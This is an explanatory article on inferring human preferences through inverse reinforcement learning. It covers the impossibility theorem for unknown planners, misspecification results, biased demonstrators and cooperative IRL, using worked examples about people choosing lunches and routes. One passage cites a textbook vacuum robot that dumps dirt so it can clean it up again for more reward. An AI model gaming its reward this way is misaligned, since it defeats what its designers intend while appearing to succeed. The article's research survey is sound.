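- Carl prefers salad and always chooses what he likes less.
- Carl doesn't care what he eats and takes cake out of habit.

An assistant that orders lunch for Carl should order cake if he loves it and salad if he hates it. If he is indifferent, either is fine.

In general, for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p maps R to π. The proof is a planner that ignores the reward and always returns π, so that p(R) = π for every R. Observing π therefore rules out no reward functions, although it does rule out planners that could never produce π.

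Watching Carl in more settings doesn't help. Suppose the canteen raises the price of cake, and he switches to salad when cake reaches €6. We can't infer from this how much he likes cake, because a man who hates cake, enjoys parting with money and always picks the worst option would switch at the same price. More generally, we can treat any number of environments as one large environment by including in the state which of them the person is in. The theorem then applies to the person's policy across all of them.

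When the planner was known, each new setting further constrained the same reward function, which could remove the ambiguity from potential shaping. An unknown planner may respond to each setting in any way, so every reward function still fits whatever Carl does.

A Bayesian observer has the same difficulty, because the likelihood of a policy depends on how probable each planner is:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p), where the sum runs over all planners p

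Suppose an observer initially believes that Carl is equally likely to love or hate cake, and that there is a 99% chance that he always chooses what he prefers and a 1% chance that he always does the opposite. After seeing him take cake once, the observer is 99% sure that he loves it. After a thousand cakes the observer is still 99% sure, because that figure is the prior probability that Carl is rational.

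### What a wrong guess can cost

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider how badly an assistant might do if it doesn't know the reward. They use a result that Everitt and colleagues published in 2017 about agents that observe a corrupted version of their reward. The regret of a policy is the best achievable return minus the return the policy achieves. If any reward function with values between −1 and 1 could be the true one, then for every policy the assistant might follow,

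largest possible regret of this policy ≥ ½ × largest possible regret of any policy

If cake is worth −1 to Carl and salad +1, ordering cake has a regret of 2, the largest possible. Ordering salad is just as bad if the values are reversed. Tossing a coin limits the regret to 1 in both cases, and the bound implies that no policy can do better.

This holds in general. Let R be the reward function under which the largest regret, M, occurs, where M is the gap between the best and worst achievable returns under R. The assistant's regret under R is the best return minus its own. Under −R, the best and worst outcomes swap, so its regret is its own return minus the worst. The two regrets add up to M, so at least one must be M/2 or more.

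The bound covers the worst case, which includes reward functions that nobody considers plausible, so it doesn't predict how an assistant would do in practice. It is also hardly new. In the reviews that the NIPS 2018 conference published with the paper, one reviewer wrote that the result essentially repeats that of Everitt and colleagues and that the argument about simplicity is the paper's main contribution.

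### Preferring the simplest explanation

Scientists face a similar problem whenever several theories fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, gives the example of a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. Occam's razor favours relativity, but a physicist who believed in the angels would make the same predictions, so the mistake would be harmless. By contrast, two accounts of Carl can make the same predictions and still lead an assistant to order different lunches.

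Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. They construct three "degenerate" pairs, which are compatible with any policy but don't capture what we would ordinarily say the person wants.

| Planner | Reward function | What this implies about Carl |
|---|---|---|
| Always returns Carl's policy | 0 everywhere | He wants nothing |
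| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever Carl does, 0 for anything else | He never makes a mistake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever Carl does, 0 for anything else | He always does the worst thing he can |

An assistant that maximised the reward of 1 for whatever Carl does could at best copy him, while one that maximised the reward of −1 for those same actions would do anything except what he would do.

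All three degenerate pairs take almost no more space to describe than the policy itself. Adding one instruction to the shortest compatible pair, to apply the planner to the reward, gives a program for the policy. A few more instructions turn that program into any of the degenerate pairs. For example, the reward of 1 for whatever Carl does needs only a rule that runs the policy and checks whether the action matches. If the shortest pair takes a million bits and each of these two steps adds 50, every degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,100 bits.

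Negation is even simpler. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that reverses the sign of the reward and then applies p. With the reward −R, −p produces the same policy as p does with R, because the two minus signs cancel. So for every reasonable account of a person, there is another of nearly the same length in which the person wants the opposite.

The few extra bits for the minus signs are not enough to rule out a demonstrator who always does the worst thing available. Engineers often describe behaviour as minimising a cost, and a program that does this is about as short as one that maximises a reward. If we read the cost as a reward, the same program describes such a demonstrator.

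These results are proved only for description languages in which the basic operations, such as applying a planner or reversing a sign, add at most a few bits. That seems a safe assumption about ordinary programming languages. It isn't true of every language, because we could invent one that encodes the correct account of Carl as a single 0 and makes every other account enormously long. Researchers have no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

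### Is the reasonable account longer?

The proofs show only that the degenerate pairs are nearly as short as the shortest pair. A simplicity prior typically halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so an explanation 100 bits longer than another is 2¹⁰⁰ times less probable, even if both are about a million bits long. If the reasonable account of Carl were the shortest pair, Occam's razor might still favour it. One NIPS reviewer of an earlier draft raised the related objection that the number of pairs within the margin grows exponentially with the size of the constant, and asked for an upper limit on the constant.

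So the argument also needs the claim that a reasonable account is well above the minimum length. Armstrong and Mindermann present this as a conjecture, with mostly qualitative support.

They first consider how much detail a reasonable account would need. In experiments by Ariely and colleagues in 2004, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's biases would have to specify the size of this error for each product, along with many other errors. The degenerate pairs contain none of this information, because in them the person is either never wrong or always wrong.

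This isn't enough by itself. The size of the error affects what people pay, so any program for the policy must include it. The shortest description of Carl's behaviour may even be a description of his wants and biases.

Armstrong and Mindermann therefore argue that a reasonable account also contains information that the policy lacks, namely which departures from the ideal count as errors. People disagree about this. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and a 1974 study in which people disagreed about the rational choice between certain gambles and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. So which parts of Carl's behaviour count as wants and which as mistakes depends partly on who is judging.

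This is better support for the conjecture, but it doesn't show how much extra information is needed. If a short program could list a thousand reasonable accounts of Carl, choosing one would take only ten more bits. Nobody has written such a program. Armstrong and Mindermann regard the long failure to find a simple rule for deriving wants from behaviour as evidence, though not proof, that none exists.

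Negation would be a problem even if the conjecture were false, because the opposite of the shortest account would still be almost as short.

Other measures of simplicity don't obviously help. We could require only the reward function to be simple, but a reward of 0 everywhere is as simple as possible. We could count running time as well as length, but the planner that ignores the reward takes hardly longer to run than the policy. Machine learning usually favours simplicity through regularisation, such as a penalty on large network weights. Rohin Shah notes in his introduction to Armstrong's post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* that the proof doesn't clearly extend to every kind of regularisation, though he thinks it suggests regularisation would fail too.

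### Assumptions that observation can't supply

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that can't be deduced from observations alone. One example is that people are closer to choosing what they want than to choosing the opposite, which rules out the cake-hater. Another is that when people express regret, they have probably made a mistake.

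The assumption about regret is plausible but needs refining. Suppose Ben's mountain pass, worth +2 when open and −4 when shut, is now open nine days out of ten. On average it is worth 1.4 more than the main road, so he should take it. When it is shut, he will probably regret his choice, even though it was a good one. The assumption should therefore apply only to regret about the decision, and the observer has to judge whether Ben regrets the decision or only its outcome.

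*Normative assumptions* shows how much we rely on such judgements. It describes three situations in which people offer more for the same goods: after seeing a random number, after a compliment from the seller instead of an insult, and after a compliment or insult when the exchange will be broadcast to the world. Although the behaviour is the same each time, the post classes the effect of the random number as a bias, the effect of the broadcast as perfectly rational, and the effect of the private compliment as somewhere in between. This classification depends on what we think people may reasonably care about.

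A comment on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives a more troubling example. An assistant might infer that someone who drinks coffee every morning would rather not, but can't wake up without it. By similar reasoning, it might infer that someone who has never tried heroin really wants it, because after trying it they would behave as if they did. Most people would find the first inference plausible and the second appalling, but both explain the person's present behaviour as a mistake.

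People disagree about how many such assumptions are needed. A commenter on Armstrong's post points out that a single observation can rule out many absurd reward functions if we add an obvious assumption. The commenter had picked up a kitchen knife and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, which is good evidence against reward functions that favour stabbing. Armstrong replies that a vast number of wrong reward functions would remain, and that ruling them all out would amount to writing the right one by hand. Neither of them shows how much information would be enough. Armstrong adds that he wants to make IRL work, not abandon it.

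Armstrong and Mindermann call their result an instance of the is–ought problem, Hume's point that statements about what ought to be don't follow from statements about what is without a further premise. They treat the reward function as the "ought" and behaviour as the "is". The comparison is only partly right. Whether Carl wants cake may be an ordinary fact about his psychology, in which case the missing premise is about how wants cause behaviour, which isn't a moral question. But if he craves cake and also wants to lose weight, someone has to decide which desire the assistant should serve, and that decision is at least partly about what ought to be.

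### Unlimited data and computing power

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano reaches a similar conclusion without the theorem. He imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The observer has to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the easy version of the problem because real observers have much less to work with, and he thinks it is still wide open.

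Suppose Carl now takes cake on 70% of days and salad on 30%. He may be a cake-lover who sometimes picks up the wrong plate, or a dieter who usually gives in to temptation. An assistant that copied him would order cake 70% of the time. To do better than Carl by his own standards, it has to identify which of his choices are mistakes. The salads are mistakes under the first account, and the cakes are under the second. Christiano therefore calls the model of human error "the main affair". Models are usually improved by making their predictions more accurate, but that can't settle which account is right, because both already predict Carl's behaviour perfectly.

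Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains where people are roughly rational, such as driving from one place to another. He doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company. He judges the problem to be difficult but does not prove that it is insoluble. He says cognitive science might solve it, but he thinks it is much more likely to show that the question was not well defined.

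### Asking people, or looking inside them

Carl can't settle what he wants just by telling the assistant that he is on a diet, because speaking is also behaviour. Christiano's table would include Carl's answer to every possible question, and every compatible pair reproduces those answers. If Carl says he loves cake, he might instead hate it and always act against his own interests, since the lie would get him more cake. His words are evidence of what he wants only if we assume something about how the two are related.

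However, speech makes the necessary assumptions much easier to supply. We can't tell from Carl taking cake whether he thinks it is a mistake, but he can tell us by saying "I ate cake again and I wish I hadn't". If we assume people usually mean what they say about their wants, every such sentence becomes evidence. The assumption needs exceptions for lies, politeness and self-deception. It is also less reliable where opinions are unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's judgements of their own values changed with the order of the questions.

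Another possible source of evidence is the process that produces the behaviour. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Her cards will almost certainly win, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls, matching his bet so that the better hand takes the money. She may want the money and expect to win because of her cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and expect to lose because he seems confident. Her action is the same in both cases, but if Alice were a computer program, we could check whether it used her cards or Bob's confidence to predict the winner.

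This works only if we know what the parts of the program represent. A variable labelled "probability of winning" might represent something else, and the parts of a brain aren't labelled.

Even complete knowledge of an agent's mechanism may not reveal what it wants. Armstrong describes an agent whose entire program is to press one button until an outsider flips a switch, then press another until the outsider flips it back. It might want to press the first button, in which case the switch works like coercive brain surgery. It might want to press the second, in which case the switch frees it from a constraint. Or the switch might change which button it enjoys pressing. The program fits all three descriptions, and the best answer for an agent this simple may be that it wants nothing. A human brain has far more structure, so the example doesn't show that neuroscience would be equally unhelpful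 in inferring human values.

Evolution does not seem to provide a suitable independent standard for deciding which behaviour is a mistake. Christiano's best guess at a principled answer to what the brain is for is "reproductive success", which he says is not what we are looking for. An assistant that used this standard would treat using contraception as a mistake, which few people would want.

### Agreement between people

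People constantly infer one another's goals, with reasonable success. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, point out that we can do this even when someone's actions fail. If Carl walks to the canteen and finds it shut, we can still infer that he wanted to eat. Their program makes similar inferences by assuming that people plan a limited way ahead, act, and then plan again. The next question for such methods, which model particular limits or biases, is how well their assumptions match real people.

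Armstrong and Mindermann agree that people often reach similar judgements about one another's wants and errors. They take this as evidence that people share assumptions beyond simplicity, and hope that a few of these, with enough data, would be sufficient to infer what someone wants. Their theorem allows for this, because it excludes only inference without assumptions. Machine learning works even though similar theorems show that no learning algorithm can succeed without assumptions.

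The comparison with machine learning is less reassuring than it sounds, though. An image classifier that relies on a bad assumption will usually make errors on new images, but if an observer wrongly assumes that Carl acts against his own wishes, observing more of his lunches will never expose the mistake. Agreement between people, including Carl, is a partial substitute for this missing test. But people may share blind spots, and they agree much more readily about simple matters such as lunch and locked doors than about how to design a city, where an AI system that could do better than people would be more useful.

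Language models may be able to learn the shared normative assumptions, so that nobody has to list them all by hand. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* claims that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was already "pretty good at extracting preferences from human data" and generally gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because such models learn from text full of people's judgements about what others want and where they go wrong. But developers still have to decide whose judgement a model should follow when Carl's friends think the cake was a mistake and Carl doesn't.

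## What happens when the model of the demonstrator is wrong

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) expect some misspecification, meaning a difference between the assumed model of behaviour and how the demonstrator really acts, in all but very narrow domains. They point out that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science. The harm from misspecification depends on whether a small error in the model causes a small or large error in the inferred reward.

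### A snack on the way to a meal

Most IRL methods use a constant discount factor, which is called exponential discounting. Psychologists have found that people's choices often fit hyperbolic discounting better. The simplest form of hyperbolic discounting divides the value of a reward by 1 + its delay.

Suppose Dina discounts in this way. A snack bar on her route sells a snack worth 6 to her, and a restaurant one step further serves a meal worth 10. Three steps before the snack bar, the snack is worth 6/4 = 1.5 and the meal 10/5 = 2.0, so she sets out for the meal. When she reaches the snack bar, the snack is worth 6 and the meal only 10/2 = 5, so she buys the snack.

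An observer who assumes exponential discounting with a factor of 0.9 will conclude that the snack is worth more than 0.9 times as much as the meal, when it is actually worth 0.6 times as much. An assistant that ordered tomorrow's lunch on this basis would order the snack, although Dina would order the meal if she were choosing today.

Changing the discount factor doesn't solve the problem. A factor below 0.6 would explain why Dina buys the snack, but it implies she would also have ordered it in advance. Under exponential discounting, the ratio between the two values stays the same as she approaches, so she would never change her mind.

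More data makes the observer more confident in the wrong answer. If the model allows for random errors, the observer can dismiss one snack as a slip. But a thousand random slips in the same direction would be very unlikely, so after a thousand lunches the observer will be almost certain that Dina prefers the snack. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a similar case, in which someone smokes every day but wishes to quit.

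### Putting the temptation into the model

Evans and colleagues built hyperbolic discounting into the behavioural model. They distinguish naive agents, who don't foresee that they will change their minds, from sophisticated agents, who do. On their map, the shortest route to a vegetarian café passes a donut shop. A naive agent who prefers the café sets off along this route and gives in at the donut shop. A sophisticated agent with similar preferences takes a longer route to avoid the temptation.

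With the right model, Dina's change of mind helps the observer estimate the meal's value. If the observer knows that the snack is worth 6, each of her choices sets a limit. She set out for the meal, so a fifth of the meal's value must exceed the snack's discounted value of 1.5. She then bought the snack, so half the meal's value must be below 6. The meal is therefore worth between 7.5 and 12, a range that includes the true value of 10, whereas the exponential model put it below 6.7.

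An observer doesn't know in advance whether a demonstrator discounts hyperbolically. Evans and colleagues therefore used Bayesian inference to jointly estimate the demonstrator's preferences, beliefs, type of discounting and level of noise. In one test, an agent chose the donut shop twice and the café once, taking the long way round to the café. Their model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for donuts and could explain the trip to the café only as noise.

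Of 50 people shown the same three trips, 54% inferred a preference for the café. With so few people, this is indistinguishable from an even split, but it does suggest that people don't simply count choices. In another experiment, 120 people who had already seen evidence that the agent liked the café rated temptation as the best explanation of its routes. But the agent was a figure on a map with no preferences of its own, so these experiments show that the model's inferences somewhat resemble people's, not that it recovers what a real person wants.

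### Measuring the error in a reward

To measure how much harm misspecification does, we need a measure of how far apart two reward functions are. Comparing their numbers directly doesn't work. Doubling all of Ana's costs changes the numbers a lot but not her best decisions. Costs of D = 0.05 for a dirty kitchen and c = 0.01 for washing up are very close to D = −0.05 and c = −0.01, but the second pair describes someone with the opposite preferences.

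Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use a measure called STARC, which removes such irrelevant differences first:

1. For each reward function, find all those that differ from it only by potential shaping or S′-redistribution, and take the one whose entries have the smallest sum of squares.
2. Divide this reward function by its length (the square root of that sum), which removes the scale.
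3. Take half the straight-line distance between the two results.

The distance is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart, which means they are roughly unrelated. A small distance also limits regret. If someone switches to a policy that the learned reward rates at least as highly, the loss in true reward, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the distance.

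In Ana's kitchen, the return of any policy is a fixed amount plus 0.4 × D − c for each evening she washes up, with later evenings discounted. All costs that make this quantity positive therefore rank policies identically. They include her true costs and the wrong ones that gradient ascent found earlier, D = 0.34 and c = −0.86, so the STARC distance between the two is 0. With the new flatmate, the quantity becomes 0.08 × D − c, which is −0.6 for the true costs and +0.89 for the wrong ones. The two now rank policies in opposite orders, so the distance is 1. A STARC distance is valid only for the dynamics and discount factor used to calculate it.

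EPIC, an older measure that Gleave and colleagues proposed in 2021, also removes shaping and scale, but S′-redistribution still affects it. Skalse and Abate show that two reward functions can have an EPIC distance close to 1 even though every standard behavioural model predicts the same behaviour for both. They therefore consider EPIC unsuitable for studying misspecification.

### Which errors the standard models tolerate

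Let f be the behavioural model that the observer assumes, and g the one that the demonstrator really follows. If the true reward function is R, the observer sees the policy g(R) and looks for a reward function R′ that explains it, so that

f(R′) = g(R)

Skalse and Abate consider a learner that assumes the demonstrator follows model f when it actually follows g. They call f ε-robust to g if the inferred reward function R′ is within a distance ε of the true reward function R, whatever R is. They also require that every policy g produces is one that f produces for some reward function, and that R′ would be within ε of R if f were correct.

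Under this definition, the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models tolerate a demonstrator's biases only if the demonstrator always acts exactly as they predict someone with a nearby reward function would. Dina's behaviour at the snack bar fits an exponential discounter whose reward function is quite different from hers, so these models do not tolerate her bias.

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Skalse and Abate worked out which errors in the model of the demonstrator leave the policy rankings or the best policies exactly right, provided that the environment stays the same.

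| Assumed model | Errors that leave the ranking of all policies right | Errors that leave the best policies right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | A wrong β | Any, if the demonstrator takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong weight on randomness | A wider class with no simple description |

The Boltzmann model is much more robust to errors about the demonstrator than the optimal model. Suppose Ben makes more mistakes when he is tired, so that no single β fits him. The Boltzmann model still identifies his best routes if he takes them more often than any others, although it may rank the other routes wrongly. Dina does not meet this condition because she usually buys the snack, though the meal is better under the observer's discount factor of 0.9.

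None of these models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. Skalse and Abate wrote in 2023 that nearly correct values would presumably give similar policies, but they proved in 2024 that this is not guaranteed.

### How a small error can ruin the inference

Suppose Ben can drive straight to work for a reward of 1, or stop at a café on the way for a reward of 0. His discount factor is 0.91, but the observer assumes 0.90. The observer could explain his behaviour with a reward of −900 for arriving at the café and +1,000 for driving on from there. At 0.90, stopping is worth −900 + 900 = 0, so this reward function fits perfectly. But at 0.91, stopping is worth −900 + 910 = 10, more than the 1 for driving straight to work, so a policy trained with Ben's real discount factor would stop at the café.

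Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen in any environment where actions make a difference, however close the two discount factors are. If the factors differ at all, a STARC distance below 0.5 can't be guaranteed. Training the policy with the observer's factor instead doesn't help, because the demonstrator's true reward function might be the one with the large offsetting terms.

Wrong assumptions about the dynamics have a similar effect through S′-redistribution. In the earlier example, the bonus for a clean kitchen and the equal penalty for a dirty one cancelled only because Ana's flatmate washed up exactly half the time. If the observer assumes this but the flatmate actually washes up 51% of the time, a bonus and penalty of 1,000 each raise the expected reward for leaving the dishes by 20.

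Both examples require absurd rewards. For Ben to stop at the café, the offsetting reward must be over 100 times what he gains by driving straight to work. An observer who could rule out such rewards would not be misled here by an error of 0.01 in the discount factor. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible reward functions may avoid some of their negative results, but the restricted set must still include the true reward function.

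A wrong model of the dynamics can cause large errors in the inferred reward even when the rewards aren't extreme. Skalse and Abate describe a grid with a slippery floor, where an agent that tries to move right is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One reward function might give +1 for all three moves, and another might give −1 for the straight move and +2 for each diagonal. Trying to go right earns an average of 1 under both. On a dry floor the agent always moves straight, so the first reward function rewards going right and the second penalises it.

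The third negative result concerns errors in the policy itself. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous behavioural model, including the Boltzmann model, can guarantee that a small change in the policy leads to only a small STARC distance between the inferred reward functions. For example, if D = 5, Ana would wash up on 50.25% of evenings with c = 1.99 and on 49.75% with c = 2.01. An observer would need more than 100,000 evenings to tell these two reward functions apart with 95% reliability, but they rank all policies in opposite orders, so their STARC distance is 1.

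However, this example is less alarming than the theorem sounds, because Ana is almost indifferent and choosing wrongly for her loses her about 0.01 per evening. The mistake counts as the largest possible under STARC because STARC measures regret relative to the gap between the best and worst policies, which is tiny here.

### A guarantee under stronger assumptions

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more optimistic conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they also start with a negative theorem. They measure the error in the behavioural model by the KL divergence, the average of log(true probability / assumed probability) over the demonstrator's actions. They show that when actions are continuous, for any recording there is a demonstrator whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model but whose reward parameters are very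 far from the inferred ones.

The proof gives the demonstrator a bias towards exactly the actions in the recording. Suppose we see someone set a dial once, on a scale from 0 to 1, and they choose 1. We would infer that they like high settings, but they might prefer low ones and also have an irresistible attraction to a tiny range around 1. If the range is narrow enough, this attraction hardly changes the distribution of their choices, yet it explains the only choice we saw. Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice.

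Their positive theorem assumes that a unique reward fits best, and that the log-likelihood curves downwards by at least some amount κ in every direction as the reward parameters change. Then

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/κ) × (average KL divergence)

With plenty of data, no model can predict the demonstrator better than the true probabilities do. So under the assumed model, the average log-likelihood of the best-fitting reward can exceed that of the true reward by at most the KL divergence. If the log-likelihood falls steeply on all sides of its peak, a small gap means the true reward is near the peak.

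This assumption excludes the cases on which Skalse and Abate's theorems about the discount factor and dynamics depend. In Ana's kitchen, raising D by 1 and c by 0.4 leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the curvature in that direction is zero and Hong and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply. If the observer already knows that c is 1 and needs to infer only D, the likelihood has a clear peak and small errors in the model have a limited effect on the estimate of D. The two papers don't contradict each other, but Hong and colleagues' guarantee holds only when something has already removed the ambiguity in the reward.

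Even then, the assumption can fail. It implies that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a small grid in which moving up is best when a reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

They also derive bounds for particular biases, which can be very loose. Suppose Ana thinks her flatmate washes up 60% of the time, when the true figure is 50%. She then washes up on 65% of evenings instead of 73%, and an observer who knows c but not her false belief will estimate D as 4 instead of 5. The KL divergence is about 0.018, but the bound for false beliefs about the dynamics guarantees only that it is below 120.

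### Tests with simulated and real demonstrators

Hong and colleagues' experiments are better evidence about typical errors. In the first set, a simulated demonstrator crossed an 8-by-4 grid towards a goal worth 3, with lava to avoid and a safer stopping place worth 1. It moved in an unintended direction 30% of the time. The researchers made it either underestimate this risk or discount the future too heavily, and varied the strength of each bias on three layouts. The observer assumed that the demonstrator was noisily optimal, with neither bias. The error in the inferred value of the goal grew with the KL divergence, and small divergences led to small errors.

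They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's position. Some demonstrators misjudged the power of their engines, and others were policies that had not finished training.

For the test with real people, the researchers recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained one policy to imitate them all. The players tended not to allow properly for gravity, and crashed before they moved far enough sideways. The researchers then gave the observer a series of behavioural models, ranging from a near-optimal player to the imitation policy itself. The closer the model was to the imitation policy, the more accurately the observer located the pad.

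This result is encouraging because the players' goal was known, so the researchers could check the answer. But the demonstrations used for inference came from the imitation policy, which blends the behaviour of ten people. The improved models were also mixtures containing more and more of the correct answer, whereas a psychologist's improved model might fix one bias and leave another. In every experiment, the observer had only one number to infer. Comparing reward parameters directly, which Skalse and Abate object to, is reasonable when the parameter is the position of a landing pad. The experiments leave open the harder question of whether errors also stay small when a neural network has thousands of parameters and many directions in which the likelihood is flat.

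### Biases that make behaviour more informative

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) used simulated people in *Human irrationality* because researchers can't choose which biases a real person has and don't know that person's true reward function. If researchers estimated the reward function by asking the person, they would need assumptions about how biases affect the answers.

They created biased demonstrators by altering parts of the Bellman equation. Changing the transition probabilities produces optimism or an illusion of control. Changing the rewards can make losses matter more than gains, and changing the discounting produces short-sightedness. They tested these demonstrators in 20 random environments with 10 states and 2 actions each. Three states carried rewards, each with four possible values, so the observer had to choose among 64 reward functions.

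When the observer knew the bias exactly, every type of bias except the distorted view of gains and losses had at least one setting that made inference more accurate than with a perfectly rational demonstrator. After 30 steps of behaviour, a certain degree of optimism was the most informative. Chan and colleagues picked the best setting of each bias after seeing the results, and many other settings made inference worse, so they claim only that biases can help.

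In one of the paper's driving examples, a rational driver stays behind another car whether or not she cares much about speed, because overtaking wouldn't benefit her in the long run. A driver who focuses on the short term starts to overtake only if she cares about speed, so her behaviour reveals her preference. Ana's lazy evenings were informative for the same reason.

The benefit depends on modelling the bias. When the observer wrongly treated a biased demonstrator as noisily rational, the result could be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. If all 64 reward functions start out equally likely, the observer in such a case ended up giving the true one a probability below 1 in 64, measured by the geometric mean. Assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than assuming noisy rationality. This agrees with Hong and colleagues' finding that a partly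 correct model helps, though neither result guarantees that it always will.

### Wrong assumptions about options and beliefs

An observer can also be wrong about which options the demonstrator had. If the canteen runs out of salad before Carl arrives, his choice of cake is no evidence that he prefers it to salad, but an observer who doesn't know about the shortage will think it is. Overlooking an option that Carl did have does less harm in this example. If the canteen also served soup and the observer didn't know, Carl's choice of cake over salad would still be evidence that he prefers cake to salad, and the observer would only miss the evidence about soup. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies such errors, and Skalse and Abate write in their summary of it that they can be catastrophic in some cases.

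False beliefs are harder to detect because an observer can't see them. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, people act on their beliefs about the consequences of their actions, so the same behaviour can reflect different preferences if the beliefs differ. Ana's 65% fits D = 5 if she overestimates how often her flatmate washes up, and fits D = 4 equally well if she judges it correctly. Asking her how often he washes up would help to tell which is true.

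Evans and colleagues' model handles this by inferring beliefs and preferences together. When the agent took the long route to the café, it passed a noodle shop that was closed. The route suggests that the agent wanted noodles if it believed the shop was open, but isn't evidence either way if it knew the shop was closed. The model kept both possibilities, along with the possibility that the agent was avoiding temptation. When 71 people explained the agent's routes in their own words without knowing what it believed, they also often mentioned false beliefs. Hong and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Reddy and colleagues in which learning a demonstrator's beliefs about the dynamics made the inferred reward more accurate.

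All these methods need someone to specify the possible biases or beliefs first. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn the biases from data instead. They represented the planner as a neural network and trained it to match the demonstrator's behaviour across a set of similar tasks. Hong and colleagues report that Shah's team concluded this is difficult without prior knowledge of the biases, as we would expect from the impossibility theorem for unknown planners.

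## Learning human values by observing people

Inferring what a person wants requires assumptions about how that person acts, and wrong assumptions can badly distort the result. Stuart Russell, who introduced the IRL problem to machine learning, accepts this but thinks that writing an AI system's objective by hand is worse. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, summarise his principles: machines should aim to realise human preferences as fully as possible, and should learn those preferences from human behaviour.

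One argument for learning values from behaviour is that people easily misstate what they want. Russell's textbook with Peter Norvig describes a vacuum robot that earns a reward for each bit of dirt it cleans up. Its best policy is to keep dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. The designer could add a penalty for dumping, but would have to think of every such loophole in advance. Behaviour reflects many concerns that nobody thinks to write down, and people produce it constantly without having to be questioned. The Google Maps model, for example, learned from 110 million trips. Russell and his co-authors also argue that a machine that is uncertain about its objective has a reason to let people correct it, which a machine with a fixed objective lacks.

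These arguments apply to both narrow and ambitious value learning. Narrow value learning means inferring what someone wants in a particular task, such as how Ana likes her kitchen kept. Ambitious value learning means inferring what she values overall, well enough for a system to act on her behalf in situations unlike any it has observed. Ana can correct a kitchen robot when its slightly wrong rewards annoy her, but a system that runs her city on slightly wrong rewards may do harm that nobody notices in time. The worry about hand-written objectives is therefore most serious for ambitious uses, but nearly all the experiments are narrow.

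### A game in which only the person knows the reward

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two problems with having a robot watch people, infer their reward function and adopt it. First, if Ana wants coffee in the morning, a robot that adopted her reward function would try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent goal of maximising Ana's reward, whatever that turns out to be. Second, standard IRL assumes the demonstrator acts as if nobody were watching. But if Ana wants a robot to learn to make coffee, she should show it where the spare beans are and what to do if the pot overheats, though neither is part of making a cup efficiently.

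Their proposal, cooperative IRL (CIRL), treats the person H and the robot R as two players in one MDP. Besides the usual states and discount factor, the game has

- a set of actions for each player
- dynamics T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), which depend on both players' actions
- a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where the parameter θ represents what the person wants
- a probability distribution over the starting state and θ.

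The game starts with a random state and a random θ. Both players know the distribution θ came from, but only the person learns its value. At each step, both see the state, choose their actions, and then see each other's actions. Both try to maximise the same total reward, which the robot can't observe. This gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, although neither is an explicit goal of the game.

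Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that at least one optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's beliefs about θ. The robot can therefore discard its past observations, as long as it keeps the probabilities it derived from them.

### When teaching beats demonstrating

In one of their examples, a person and a robot make office supplies. The person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

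Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. A person who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expected this kind of demonstration would infer that θ is somewhere below 0.5, take the average, 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, her own work is worth 1.00, which is 0.02 less. But the robot then infers that she values both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

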